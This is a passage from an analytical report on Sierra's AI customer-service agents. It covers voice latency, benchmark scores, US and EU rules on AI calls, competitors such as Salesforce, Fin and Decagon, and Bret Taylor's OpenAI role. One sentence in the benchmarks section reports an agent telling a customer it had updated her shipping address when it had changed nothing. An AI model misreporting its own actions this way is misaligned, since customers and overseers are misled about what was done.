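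Finally, a speech model reads the reply aloud, starting before the full text is ready. Sierra stores recordings of common phrases, such as greetings, so they play immediately. If the order system is slow, the agent can say something like "Let me pull up your order details" while it waits.

### Where the seconds go

People usually leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between turns in conversation, although preparing to speak takes more than 600, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). They do this by predicting when the other person will finish and preparing a reply in advance. An AI agent that waits for silence before it starts preparing a reply will respond late.

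The table compares the delays in the Salesforce and Cisco systems with a latency budget from *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on a voice system for healthcare. All figures are in milliseconds.

| Step | Qiu and colleagues | Lukacsy and Jain | *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of speech | 700 | about 500 | 150–300, including transcription |
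| Finishing the transcript | 402 | not given separately | included above |
| First words from the language model | 457 | prepared in advance | 500 |
| First sound from the speech model | 221 | 10–20 | 100–200 |
| Phone network | not included | about 500 | not included |

Qiu and colleagues report that overlapping the steps cut the delay to 755 milliseconds: 296 for the language model's first word, 143 to complete a sentence and 316 to produce speech. That total excludes transcription and the 700 milliseconds of silence, so a caller would wait almost a second and a half, even before any delay on the phone line.

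Cisco reports a total delay of about 1.3 seconds on real phone lines. It does this by preparing the start of an answer while the caller is still speaking, then continuing from there once the full answer is ready. The opening, such as "I'm happy to help", has to be vague enough to suit whatever the caller says next.

Waits can be much longer in practice. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested three voice agents by playing them recordings of a truck operator haggling over freight rates and timing the replies from the listener's side. Two agents used a chain of separate models, and the third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly. With no phone network involved, the median waits were 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for the chains and 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live.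 Using a tool added about a second in every case.

The same experiment shows why suppliers' own figures can mislead. OpenAI advertises a delay of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, and the model did start to answer that quickly by its own timestamps. But the full wait was longer, and most of the extra time was the audio travelling through OpenAI's service. Sierra says it measures from the true end of the customer's speech to the first relevant words of the reply, which is the right interval, but it doesn't publish the result in milliseconds.

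### One model instead of a chain

In a chain, the language model receives only a transcript, so it can't tell whether "fine" sounded cheerful or furious. Speech-to-speech models process the sound itself. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that OpenAI's earlier speech-to-speech models still relied on a separate detector to decide when the user had finished. GPT-Live doesn't, because it is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time.

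Sierra can use speech-to-speech models but says large companies usually need more reliability and visibility into each step than these models offer. With a chain of separate models, an engineer can read the transcript to see whether the agent misheard the order number or misapplied the policy. A shop's order system also needs text, and Sierra jokes that nobody can look up an order by sending voice tokens, the units of sound that speech-to-speech models produce.

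GPT-Live partly avoids that problem by keeping the conversation going while a separate text model handles difficult questions and tool use. A chain is therefore no longer the only option for calls that require more than conversation.

The speed advantage of speech models depends on the chain they are compared with. In the freight test, GPT-Live was less than 0.2 seconds faster than the better chain, a difference too small to rule out chance. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested agents that had to use tools. Its chain took 10.1 seconds to complete a task, compared with 4.3 for Google's Gemini Live 3.1 and 6.9 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. That chain ran its steps one after another, which Sierra says it avoids.

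Chained systems can also be very reliable. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* has people complete the same task with two unidentified voice agents and choose the one they prefer. ElevenLabs' chained system completed 90.5% of its tasks, more than most of the speech models near the top of the table, though xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7%. People's favourite was a version of Gemini that completed only 74.6%, so a company that chooses an agent by how pleasant it sounds in a demonstration could easily pick a less reliable one.

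### Interruptions, accents and spelled names

People make small noises such as "mm-hmm", which linguists call backchannels, to show that they are listening. An AI agent should keep talking when it hears one, but stop for a real interruption, such as "wait, that's the wrong order".

Agents can confuse the two. In the freight test, the truck operator said things like "ok" while the agent was still speaking. The chained agents stopped almost every time, and in 5 of 30 calls they took an "ok" as acceptance and registered a deal, which GPT-Live never did. The chains ran on default settings, so a careful developer could reduce these errors, for example by requiring a clear yes before the agent commits to anything.

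The chains are also weak on numbers. They got about 13% of sums of money wrong, compared with 5% to 6% of words overall, while GPT-Live got less than 3% of sums wrong. A low overall error rate can therefore hide mistakes in the few words that matter most. All the recordings came from one Spanish speaker, so the exact rates may not apply to other callers.

Sierra's researchers and a colleague from Princeton tested accents and noise more broadly in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026). They had synthetic callers speak to voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the shop tasks, they added accents, background noise and more natural turn-taking separately, then together.

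| Condition | Average score on shop tasks |
|---|---|
| Clear American speech, no interruptions | 55% |
| With background noise and a poor connection | 51% |
| With interruptions, coughs and backchannels | 47% |
| With varied accents | 44% |
| All of these together | 38% |

Accents affected some models much more than others. xAI's score fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell by only one percentage point. A company could choose a model that works well for most of its callers and still give much worse service to those with a particular accent. The accents came from a speech generator, so tests with real speakers would be better evidence.

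The most common obstacle was confirming who was calling. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't find the account. Phone audio makes this harder because it cuts the high frequencies that help distinguish letters such as F and S. An agent that hears "Mae Davies" won't find Mei Davis's water bottle order, even if it knows the returns policy well.

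Cigna's 80% cut in authentication time is more impressive than it first appears, because the insurer's agent handles a step that voice models often get wrong. But the figure measures only speed, and Sierra doesn't say how many patients fail the check.

### Voice tests in 2026

*τ-Voice* uses 278 tasks from Sierra's text tests, with the same rules, tools and correct answers, so its scores show how much worse AI does on the phone than in writing. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing. The best voice model in the original paper completed 51% with clear audio and 38% in realistic conditions.

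Transcription errors caused only part of the gap. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and found reasoning errors at least as often as transcription errors. In one call, the agent told the customer that it had updated her shipping address when it hadn't made any change in the system. Text models have an advantage here because they can reason for a minute without keeping a caller waiting in silence.

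Voice models then improved quickly. In Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best score under realistic conditions rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Sierra credits most of the latest jump to a speech model that reasons before it acts.

Artificial Analysis measured that Grok model at only 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The two testers' results differ by 15 points, so small improvements may come from differences in how the test was run, though larger ones are harder to dismiss. On a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜* lists Phonic 1 at 79.9%, a version of GPT-Live at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. The order of those three is uncertain because GPT-Live received extra instructions that the others didn't. Still, the best voice models are now close to the 85%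 that text models scored.

*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores from a broader test, run in August, of five voice models on banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and giving directions to a pedestrian. The best model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of the tasks, and its chance of completing the same task three times in a row was roughly half that. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67% of the travel tasks but only 20% of the banking ones. Newer models would probably do better, but that gap matters for Sierra because many of its customers are banks.

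Agents misheard about one in six spoken credentials in the *DuplexWorld* calls. If a bank asks for two credentials and the errors are independent, an agent will hear both correctly on the first attempt only 69% of the time. It can ask again, but that makes the call longer and irritates the customer. The bank could also text the caller a code, so that they don't have to spell anything.

Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic took turns fairly smoothly and was the best at ignoring irrelevant sounds, but it completed about 1% of the tasks. Bhosale and colleagues also found that a model's voice quality barely predicted whether it could complete the tasks.

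Like the text scores, these results are for models without Sierra's additions. Sierra does have access to real calls. Barres, who co-created *τ-Voice*, lists a related test from April 2026 called μ-Bench. It measures transcription on 4,270 utterances from real customer calls, but not whether an agent then solves the caller's problem.

### The Cerebral Valley Voice Summit

On 6 May 2026, two days after Sierra announced its round, Taylor spoke at the Cerebral Valley Voice Summit in San Francisco. More than 200 founders, investors and others attended, according to Newcomer's *13 Videos From the Cerebral Valley Voice Summit*. Taylor said, "It feels like we're in this stage of the internet before broadband."

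The comparison to dial-up internet suits Sierra's investors because it implies that most of the growth is still to come. It was also fair in May. Dial-up was useful but slow and unreliable, and the best voice models took seconds to answer and failed at least a third of Sierra's own test.

Speakers disagreed about how human an agent should sound. Justin Uberti, who leads OpenAI's work on real-time AI, said an agent had to be "a great talker", but admitted there was usually a trade-off between conversation and intelligence. Dylan Fox, founder of the speech recognition company AssemblyAI, argued that people don't necessarily want every agent to pretend to be alive.

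Fox's argument is stronger for most of Sierra's calls. Someone returning boots mainly wants the refund, and an agent that sounds human but can't find the order may annoy her more than one that is plainly a machine. A natural voice matters more in sales, where the agent has to keep people on the line. But a customer who later learns that a friendly salesperson was software may feel tricked.

Russ d'Sa, founder of LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, pointed out that faster connections can also make agents smarter. If the network carries the sound 300 milliseconds faster, the model can use that time to process its response without making the caller wait any longer. This supports Taylor's comparison, since better infrastructure could improve the agents even if the models stayed the same.

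Scott Stephenson of Deepgram, which makes speech recognition software, has his own "voice Turing Test", which an agent passes if a person talks to it for five minutes without realising that it isn't human. He said no model had passed yet and predicted that one would by the end of the year, thanks to better memory for context.

At the end of November, his prediction had a month left and the evidence was mixed. Models had become much better at customer-service tasks since May, but that didn't mean they could pass for human. In the November freight test, GPT-Live still took 2.4 seconds to reply, about 12 times the usual gap between people, and many callers would notice that within five minutes. The Speech Agent Arena can't show whether models pass for human because its users know they are comparing two machines.

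The day after the summit, OpenAI released new voice models, including GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes it as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-level reasoning. The model scored 39.8% on *τ-Voice* in Artificial Analysis' tests, so stronger reasoning alone didn't close the gap with text.

### Horizon and outbound calls

Horizon, which Sierra launched on 16 July 2026 according to Futurum Group's *Sierra's Partnership with Plaid*, initiates contact. Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* gives the example of an American healthcare provider that uses Horizon to book patients with specialists. One booking can take dozens of calls and texts with the patient, the specialist and the referring doctor. The agent tracks them all and decides whom to contact next.

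Sierra says Horizon learns from each sale or rejection and can choose the offer a customer is most likely to accept. This makes Horizon valuable to a lender, but also riskier than an agent that answers product questions. The Next Web's *Talkdesk wants its AI agents to call your customers*, about a rival product, notes that a company calling someone has to guess that they are interested, and can alienate many people if it guesses wrong.

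American law is also much stricter about these calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires a person's consent before a company calls their mobile phone with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and written consent if the call is for marketing. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A lender therefore generally needs a person's written consent before it can have Horizon call their mobile phone to sell refinancing.

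People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly. A campaign of 10,000 such calls could cost $5 million to $15 million. At a hypothetical fee of $100 per completed refinancing, Sierra would have to complete 50,000 refinancings to earn $5 million.

The FCC's ruling has been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of this law. A judge could now disagree that an AI agent's voice is artificial, but few large banks would want to run a sales campaign that depends on that.

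The law is less of an obstacle when Horizon contacts a company's existing customers, many of whom agreed to calls when they gave their number. But consent to appointment reminders doesn't cover sales calls, so the company needs accurate records of what each person agreed to. Sierra says Horizon lets companies require human approval for certain actions and see why the agent didn't contact someone, but these controls help only if the consent records are correct.

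### Disclosure and the right to a person

In August 2024, the FCC proposed that companies using AI to make calls say so when they ask for consent and again at the start of each call. It had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025. Some states have their own rules, such as Utah, which requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Sierra can still make its European agents sound natural, but they have to identify themselves more clearly the more human they sound.

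Giving callers a legal right to reach a person would affect Sierra's revenue more directly. In July 2025, US senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to disclose their use of AI and transfer callers to a person in the United States on request. It had not become law by the end of 2025. In December 2025, Spain passed a law that gives customers of large companies the right to speak to a person and allows companies a year to adapt.

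Rules like these wouldn't stop an AI agent from answering first, and a good agent could still solve many problems before the caller asked for a person. But Sierra pays for the models from the moment the agent picks up, and it usually earns nothing from a caller who immediately asks for a person.

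## Whether rivals could take the market

Sierra's investors could do badly even if companies hand most of their customer service to AI agents. If several sellers offer agents that work about equally well, customers can bargain the price down to near the cost of running a conversation. Sierra faces this threat from incumbents such as Salesforce, the developers whose models it rents, and start-ups with nearly the same product.

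### Incumbents already hold the records

An AI agent needs a shopper's order history to process a return, and many companies keep their customer records in software from Salesforce or Zendesk. Their own AI agents can start with access to those records, under a contract the company has already signed. Sierra has to secure access and a new contract with each company.

Incumbents can also restrict others' access to the records. In May 2025, Salesforce changed the rules of Slack, its workplace messaging app, to stop other software companies from copying messages in bulk and storing them. That hurt Glean, a start-up whose search tool relied on such copies. Salesforce could similarly hinder Sierra, for example by charging for every lookup.

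The best evidence that Sierra can compete with Salesforce is that it already sells to Salesforce's customers. The Information, citing a consultant who works with those customers, reports that SiriusXM and Sonos are among those that signed with Sierra. Both could have bought an agent from Salesforce, which already held their records. Large companies also spread their data across many systems. Bank balances and insurance claims are usually stored outside Salesforce, so its agent, like Sierra's, needs new connections to reach them.

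Asplund thinks agent companies could instead threaten systems like Salesforce, first by coming between businesses and those systems, and then by replacing them. If an agent reads and updates the records itself, staff have less reason to open Salesforce's software. But businesses still need somewhere to store the records, and moving a large company's database is slow and risky, so Salesforce could lose user subscriptions long before customers moved their data elsewhere.

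### Salesforce's agents and prices

Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, is much bigger than Sierra. Salesforce (2026) put Agentforce's ARR at $1.2 billion, up 205% in a year, for the quarter that ended four days before Sierra announced its May round. Agentforce added about $800 million in those 12 months, twice Sierra's ARR in October.

This casts doubt on Taylor's claim in May that Sierra was several times the size of its nearest rival. Agentforce also covers sales, marketing and other work, and Salesforce didn't give a separate figure for customer service. But if customer service made up even a sixth of Agentforce's ARR, it would have matched the $200 million in ARR that Sacra estimates Sierra had that month.

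Salesforce has also changed how it charges. Agentforce launched in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent succeeded. Morgan's *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?* describes the two methods that followed. Flex Credits charge for each action an agent takes, and Help Agent charges only for resolved issues. At the 2025 list price of $0.10 per action, an agent that looked up the order for the tight boots, checked the policy, registered the return and started the refund would cost the shop $0.40 instead of the original $2.

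The arithmetic doesn't support Taylor's argument that charging by the seat will hold incumbents back. Suppose a support worker handles 10,000 contacts a year using software that costs $2,000 per seat. If an AI agent resolves 70% of the contacts and the customer cuts its seats in proportion, the incumbent loses $1,400 in seat revenue. At Help Agent's price of $2 per resolution, it gains $14,000. Salespeople who earn commission on seats might still resist, but the incumbent can change how it pays them.

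Zendesk is also moving toward charging for results, according to Stanciuc. Morgan concludes that Sierra didn't invent outcome-based pricing but may stand out for making it so central to its pitch. He adds that Salesforce probably won't price everything this way, because much of its software supports work without a clear yes-or-no result. That might leave Sierra with a simpler offer, but customers who want to pay by result can now buy from other companies.

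The competition is also personal. Taylor ran Salesforce alongside its founder, Marc Benioff, and The Information calls their rivalry one of the most intense in Silicon Valley. Peter Fenton, who backed Sierra, told the publication that Taylor had "an immense admiration for Marc" and knew Benioff would be a formidable opponent. Taylor knows how Salesforce sells and where its customers are unhappy, which should help Sierra, though his knowledge has become more dated since he left.

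### The purchase of Fin

Salesforce agreed on 15 June 2026 to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. It expected to complete the deal in its fourth fiscal quarter, which starts in November, but finished early. Salesforce (2026) announced the completion on 10 September and said that Fin would join its AI Labs and keep serving its existing customers.

Fin brought more than 30,000 of those customers. Sacra's estimate of $400 million in ARR works out to about $13,000 per customer, compared with an average of $250,000 for Sierra's customers in November 2025. Salesforce said Fin's quick setup would suit small and medium-sized businesses especially well, and offered Agentforce for more tailored projects at large companies. So for now, Sierra's main rival at Salesforce is still Agentforce.

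Fin's technology could be the more important part of the deal. Fin's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude in 2024, but the company has since developed its own customer support model, Apex. Salesforce says Apex resolves more problems than the best general models on the market, and puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76%. Fin counts some conversations as resolved when the customer simply leaves, so that rate isn't comparable with the 70% that Sierra reports for Singtel. If Salesforce puts Fin's models into Agentforce, though, it could offer a better agent to the banks and insurers that Sierra wants as customers.

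Salesforce may make more acquisitions. Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*, relays a Business Insider report that Salesforce had held talks to buy Listen Labs, whose AI interviews people for market research, at 67 times revenue. The talks could still have failed, and Listen Labs doesn't compete directly with Sierra, but the talks suggest that Salesforce will consider paying start-up valuations for AI it wants.

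### Model makers as competitors

Model makers could take customers from Sierra by selling their own agents. Ordinary models with basic instructions nearly solved Sierra's phone support test, which uses simulated customers, within 18 months. If models keep improving like that, the supervisors, workflows and testing that Sierra adds will matter less, and a company might buy its agent directly from the model maker. A model maker could also set a price that Sierra couldn't match, because Sierra has to pay the model maker's profit margin on every conversation.

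Google competes most directly with Sierra. It has sold AI for contact centres since the late 2010s, and its Customer Engagement Suite includes agents that talk to customers and tools that help human staff. In January 2026, it launched Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, which combines shopping and customer service agents. The grocery chain Kroger and the home improvement retailer Lowe's were among the first to adopt it.

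OpenAI first sold components that programmers could use to build their own agents. These included AgentKit, a set of tools released in October 2025, and voice models for agents that answer the phone. In February 2026, it launched Frontier, a platform on which large companies build and manage agents across their business, with help from OpenAI's engineers. The insurer State Farm was an early user. OpenAI also named the specialist companies Sierra and Decagon among its Frontier partners, although Frontier could replace part of what they do.

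Anthropic sells Claude to businesses that build their own agents and publishes instructions for building a customer support agent. A company with good programmers can follow them without Sierra. The company would then have to connect the agent to its systems, test it and keep it working, which is most of what Sierra charges for.

Taylor told Fortune in 2024 that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI "in addition to a number of others". Sierra didn't name its suppliers in its November 2026 announcement. It presented the mix of models as a service that saves customers from worrying about which one to use.

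That freedom to change models protects Sierra well against any single supplier. If OpenAI raised its prices or kept its best model for its own agents, Sierra could move work to Anthropic, Google or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The freedom would help much less if all the leading model makers sold customer service agents and charged outsiders more. Sierra could then rely on open-weight models and train them further, as Fin has done, but the results would have to be good enough that customers didn't notice a drop in quality.

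Model makers could also enter Sierra's market by serving the customers who need help. A customer might ask ChatGPT to return her boots instead of contacting the shop herself. The shop would still need a system to check the policy and issue the refund, but it would have less use for a friendly voice or a well-timed sales offer. Sierra seems to take this seriously, since its website offers companies a white paper on preparing for personal agents.

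### Taylor's two jobs

Taylor became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023, when he was already setting up Sierra. He therefore oversees a company that supplies Sierra and could take its customers.

Shortly before Sierra's launch, Bret Taylor told Fortune he would step out of OpenAI's decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap" (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*). He said that his job at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations, and that Sierra worked at "a slightly higher altitude". OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence, while Sierra was making a product for businesses. Robison contrasted Taylor's choice with Reid Hoffman's decision to leave OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with his other AI investments.

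Taylor was still chairing OpenAI in November 2026, according to Stanciuc. Neither Sierra nor OpenAI appears to have published a record of when he has recused himself, so outsiders can't tell whether he has kept his promise to do so.

The promise has also become harder to keep. OpenAI now sells businesses a platform for building agents, and Sierra pays to use OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's decisions about prices, voice models and new business products could all affect Sierra. Taylor has a conflict of interest if he takes part in most of these decisions, but if he sits most of them out, OpenAI's chair is absent from some of its biggest commercial decisions. Apple faced this problem with Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, who left Apple's board in 2009 after Google moved into phones. Steve Jobs said Schmidt would have had to miss more and more of the board's meetings.

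Recusal also doesn't change what Taylor knows. If he learns at an OpenAI board meeting that a better voice model is coming in March, he will still know it when Sierra plans its spring releases. Sierra's rivals, including Decagon, have reason to dislike this if they also buy from OpenAI. Sierra's shareholders might worry instead that he would be slow to treat OpenAI as a competitor.

The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Fortune reported both roles on the day of Sierra's launch, so customers and investors have been able to judge the conflict. Taylor took the OpenAI job during a crisis, and an experienced chair may be worth some inconvenience. Sierra can also move work to other suppliers' models, which limits how much it gains from favourable treatment by OpenAI.

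American antitrust law could eventually force Taylor to give up his role at either OpenAI or Sierra. The Clayton Act generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, even if that person recuses themselves. It makes an exception when the sales on which the companies compete are less than 2% of either company's total. If OpenAI had $30 billion in yearly revenue, it could sell almost $600 million of products that compete with Sierra's before losing that exception. Taylor's position is therefore safest while OpenAI remains mainly a supplier to Sierra.

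In July 2026, OpenAI appointed Robin Vince, the chief executive of BNY, to its board (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). This gave Taylor another tie to one of Sierra's customers. Nothing suggests that the appointment influenced BNY's purchase, but Vince now helps to oversee a company that could offer BNY an alternative to Sierra.

### Alphabet on both sides

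Alphabet is in a similar position because it owns Google and supplies the money that GV invests. If Sierra wins customers from Google, Alphabet gets some of the benefit through its stake, but that stake would be too small to make Google hold back. Even if GV bought half of the shares on offer in May, its stake from that round would be about 3% of Sierra, worth roughly $900 million at the November valuation. Alphabet, by comparison, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025.

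The bigger risk for Sierra is that a large investor usually sees accounts and plans that would be useful to a competitor. GV makes its own investment decisions and has a strong reason to keep such information from Google, since founders would otherwise refuse its money. Such arrangements can still go wrong. GV invested in the taxi company Uber in 2013, and an Alphabet executive sat on Uber's board until 2016, when he left because the two companies were becoming competitors. Alphabet's self-driving car company sued Uber in 2017.

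GV's investment is also mild evidence in Sierra's favour, because GV has close ties to Google, which competes with Sierra. But GV may have expected both companies to do well.

### Decagon and Parloa

Decagon's product is the most like Sierra's. Its agents can issue refunds and change subscriptions, and its tools let people who don't write code set the rules, according to Contrary Research. Sacra reports that customers can pay per conversation or, at a higher rate, per resolution.

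Decagon raised $250 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4.5 billion, including the new money (Bloomberg Government, *AI Customer Support Startup Decagon Valued at $4.5 Billion*, 2026). Decagon (2026) said it had added more than 100 large customers in its last fiscal year, including Deutsche Telekom and the payments company Block. In March, its chief executive, Zhang, announced that staff had sold shares at the same valuation (*Decagon closes employee tender at $4.5 billion valuation*, 2026).

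Parloa, a Berlin company that started with phone calls, raised $350 million at a $3 billion valuation in the same month as Decagon. The insurer Allianz is one of its customers.

| Seller | Latest valuation or sale price | Latest revenue figure (annualized) |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra | $30 billion (November 2026) | over $400 million (October 2026) |
| Agentforce | part of Salesforce | $1.2 billion (April 2026), not only customer service |
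| Fin | $3.6 billion (June 2026) | about $400 million (September 2026) |
| Decagon | $4.5 billion (January 2026) | over $100 million (2026) |
| Parloa | $3 billion (January 2026) | over $50 million (January 2026) |

The Decagon revenue figure comes from Newcomer's *Decagon Hit $100 Million Betting Against Forward Deployed Engineers*, which adds that this leaves Decagon far from first place. Decagon's revenue was about a third of Sierra's at the end of 2025. If it was still close to $100 million in October, it was about a quarter of Sierra's by then, even though it had more than doubled since the end of 2025.

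That month, Business Insider reported that Decagon had hired an investment bank and was looking for buyers. According to 何's account of the report, *AI Agent 新創 Decagon 傳洽談出售，ServiceNow 考慮出手* (2026), Decagon had held early talks with ServiceNow and other companies but might raise more money instead. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon* (2026) reported that ServiceNow denied being interested.

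The report about Decagon fits the view that Sierra is pulling ahead of the other start-ups, because a founder who expected to overtake Sierra would probably be in no hurry to sell. It doesn't necessarily mean Decagon is in trouble, since buyers often pay well above the last valuation for fast-growing AI companies. A sale could even make things harder for Sierra, because Decagon would gain a large company's sales force and existing contracts, as Fin did when Salesforce bought it.

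### The cost of switching

Sierra and Salesforce don't say in their announcements how many customers have moved from one agent to another. Such figures would mean little so far, because most of Sierra's contracts are too new to have come up for renewal. It is easier to work out what a customer would have to do to leave.

The imaginary retailer gets a million contacts a year and pays Sierra $1.50 for each of 700,000 resolutions. To switch to a rival, it would have to connect the new agent to its order system, write its returns policy into the rival's tools, build new tests and get approval from its security team. Sierra's launch times of five to ten weeks help it win customers, but if a rival can work as fast, a customer could leave just as quickly.

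Much of the material would be easy to move. The retailer owns its policies and presumably has records of its past conversations. Ghostwriter turns these kinds of documents into an agent, and a rival with a similar tool could use the same ones. The retailer could also send the new agent a tenth of its contacts at first, compare the results, and switch fully only if it liked them.

If the retailer switched to Fin at $0.99 per resolution, and Fin also resolved 70% of contacts, the retailer would save $357,000 a year. That would cover a $250,000 switching project in about eight months.

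But the saving depends heavily on the resolution rate, because every contact the agent fails to resolve costs $6 in staff time. At 65%, the retailer would save only about $107,000 a year. At 63%, it would save almost nothing, even though Fin charged a third less than Sierra. A slightly better agent can therefore justify a much higher price, which would help Sierra if its agents are better, but no public comparison on the same customers shows whether they are.

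Switching is harder at a bank, where an agent may need access to dozens of systems and have to satisfy regulators as well as the bank. A failed switch could leave thousands of customers unable to reach their money. Banks change important software slowly for these reasons, so Sierra's contracts with them are probably safer than its contracts with shops.

### What a rival could copy

Sierra's freedom to switch between AI models is the advantage rivals can copy most easily. A start-up can rent models from the same suppliers, or use a service such as OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many of them. Stripe has reportedly bought OpenRouter for about $8 billion. The model makers are the exception, since OpenAI is unlikely to run its agents on Anthropic's Claude even when Claude does better. Google is more flexible, because its cloud business already sells Anthropic's models alongside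 its own.

Connections to company systems take more work. Sierra offers many ready-made ones, but an incumbent starts with direct access to its own records. AI also now writes much of the code that links systems. Experience connecting many insurers' odd old claims systems is worth more than the connectors themselves, and a rival can get it only from similar projects.

Opinions differ on Sierra's deployment staff. Asplund says they handled the coding and connections for early customers, which helped Sierra sign companies that couldn't have built an agent alone. Newcomer reports that Decagon's Jesse Zhang sees long-term embedded engineers as a sign that the software doesn't work. Zhang wants customers to change their agents themselves, with little help.

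Zhang's approach should be cheaper and might win companies with capable technical teams. A cautious insurer may prefer to have Sierra's engineers on site. But those engineers give Sierra little protection from rivals, because Salesforce and OpenAI can afford to hire as many as Sierra can.

References in regulated industries are the hardest to copy, because a rival can't buy them. Sierra's November list of customers includes HSBC, Santander and large American banks. But Salesforce has long relationships with many of the same companies, and Decagon and Parloa are also collecting references. Sacra lists banks, airlines and telecoms companies among Decagon's customers. A bank choosing its first agent in 2024 had few others to ask, but by 2027 it should be able to find references for several sellers, unless Sierra signs most of the large banks before then.
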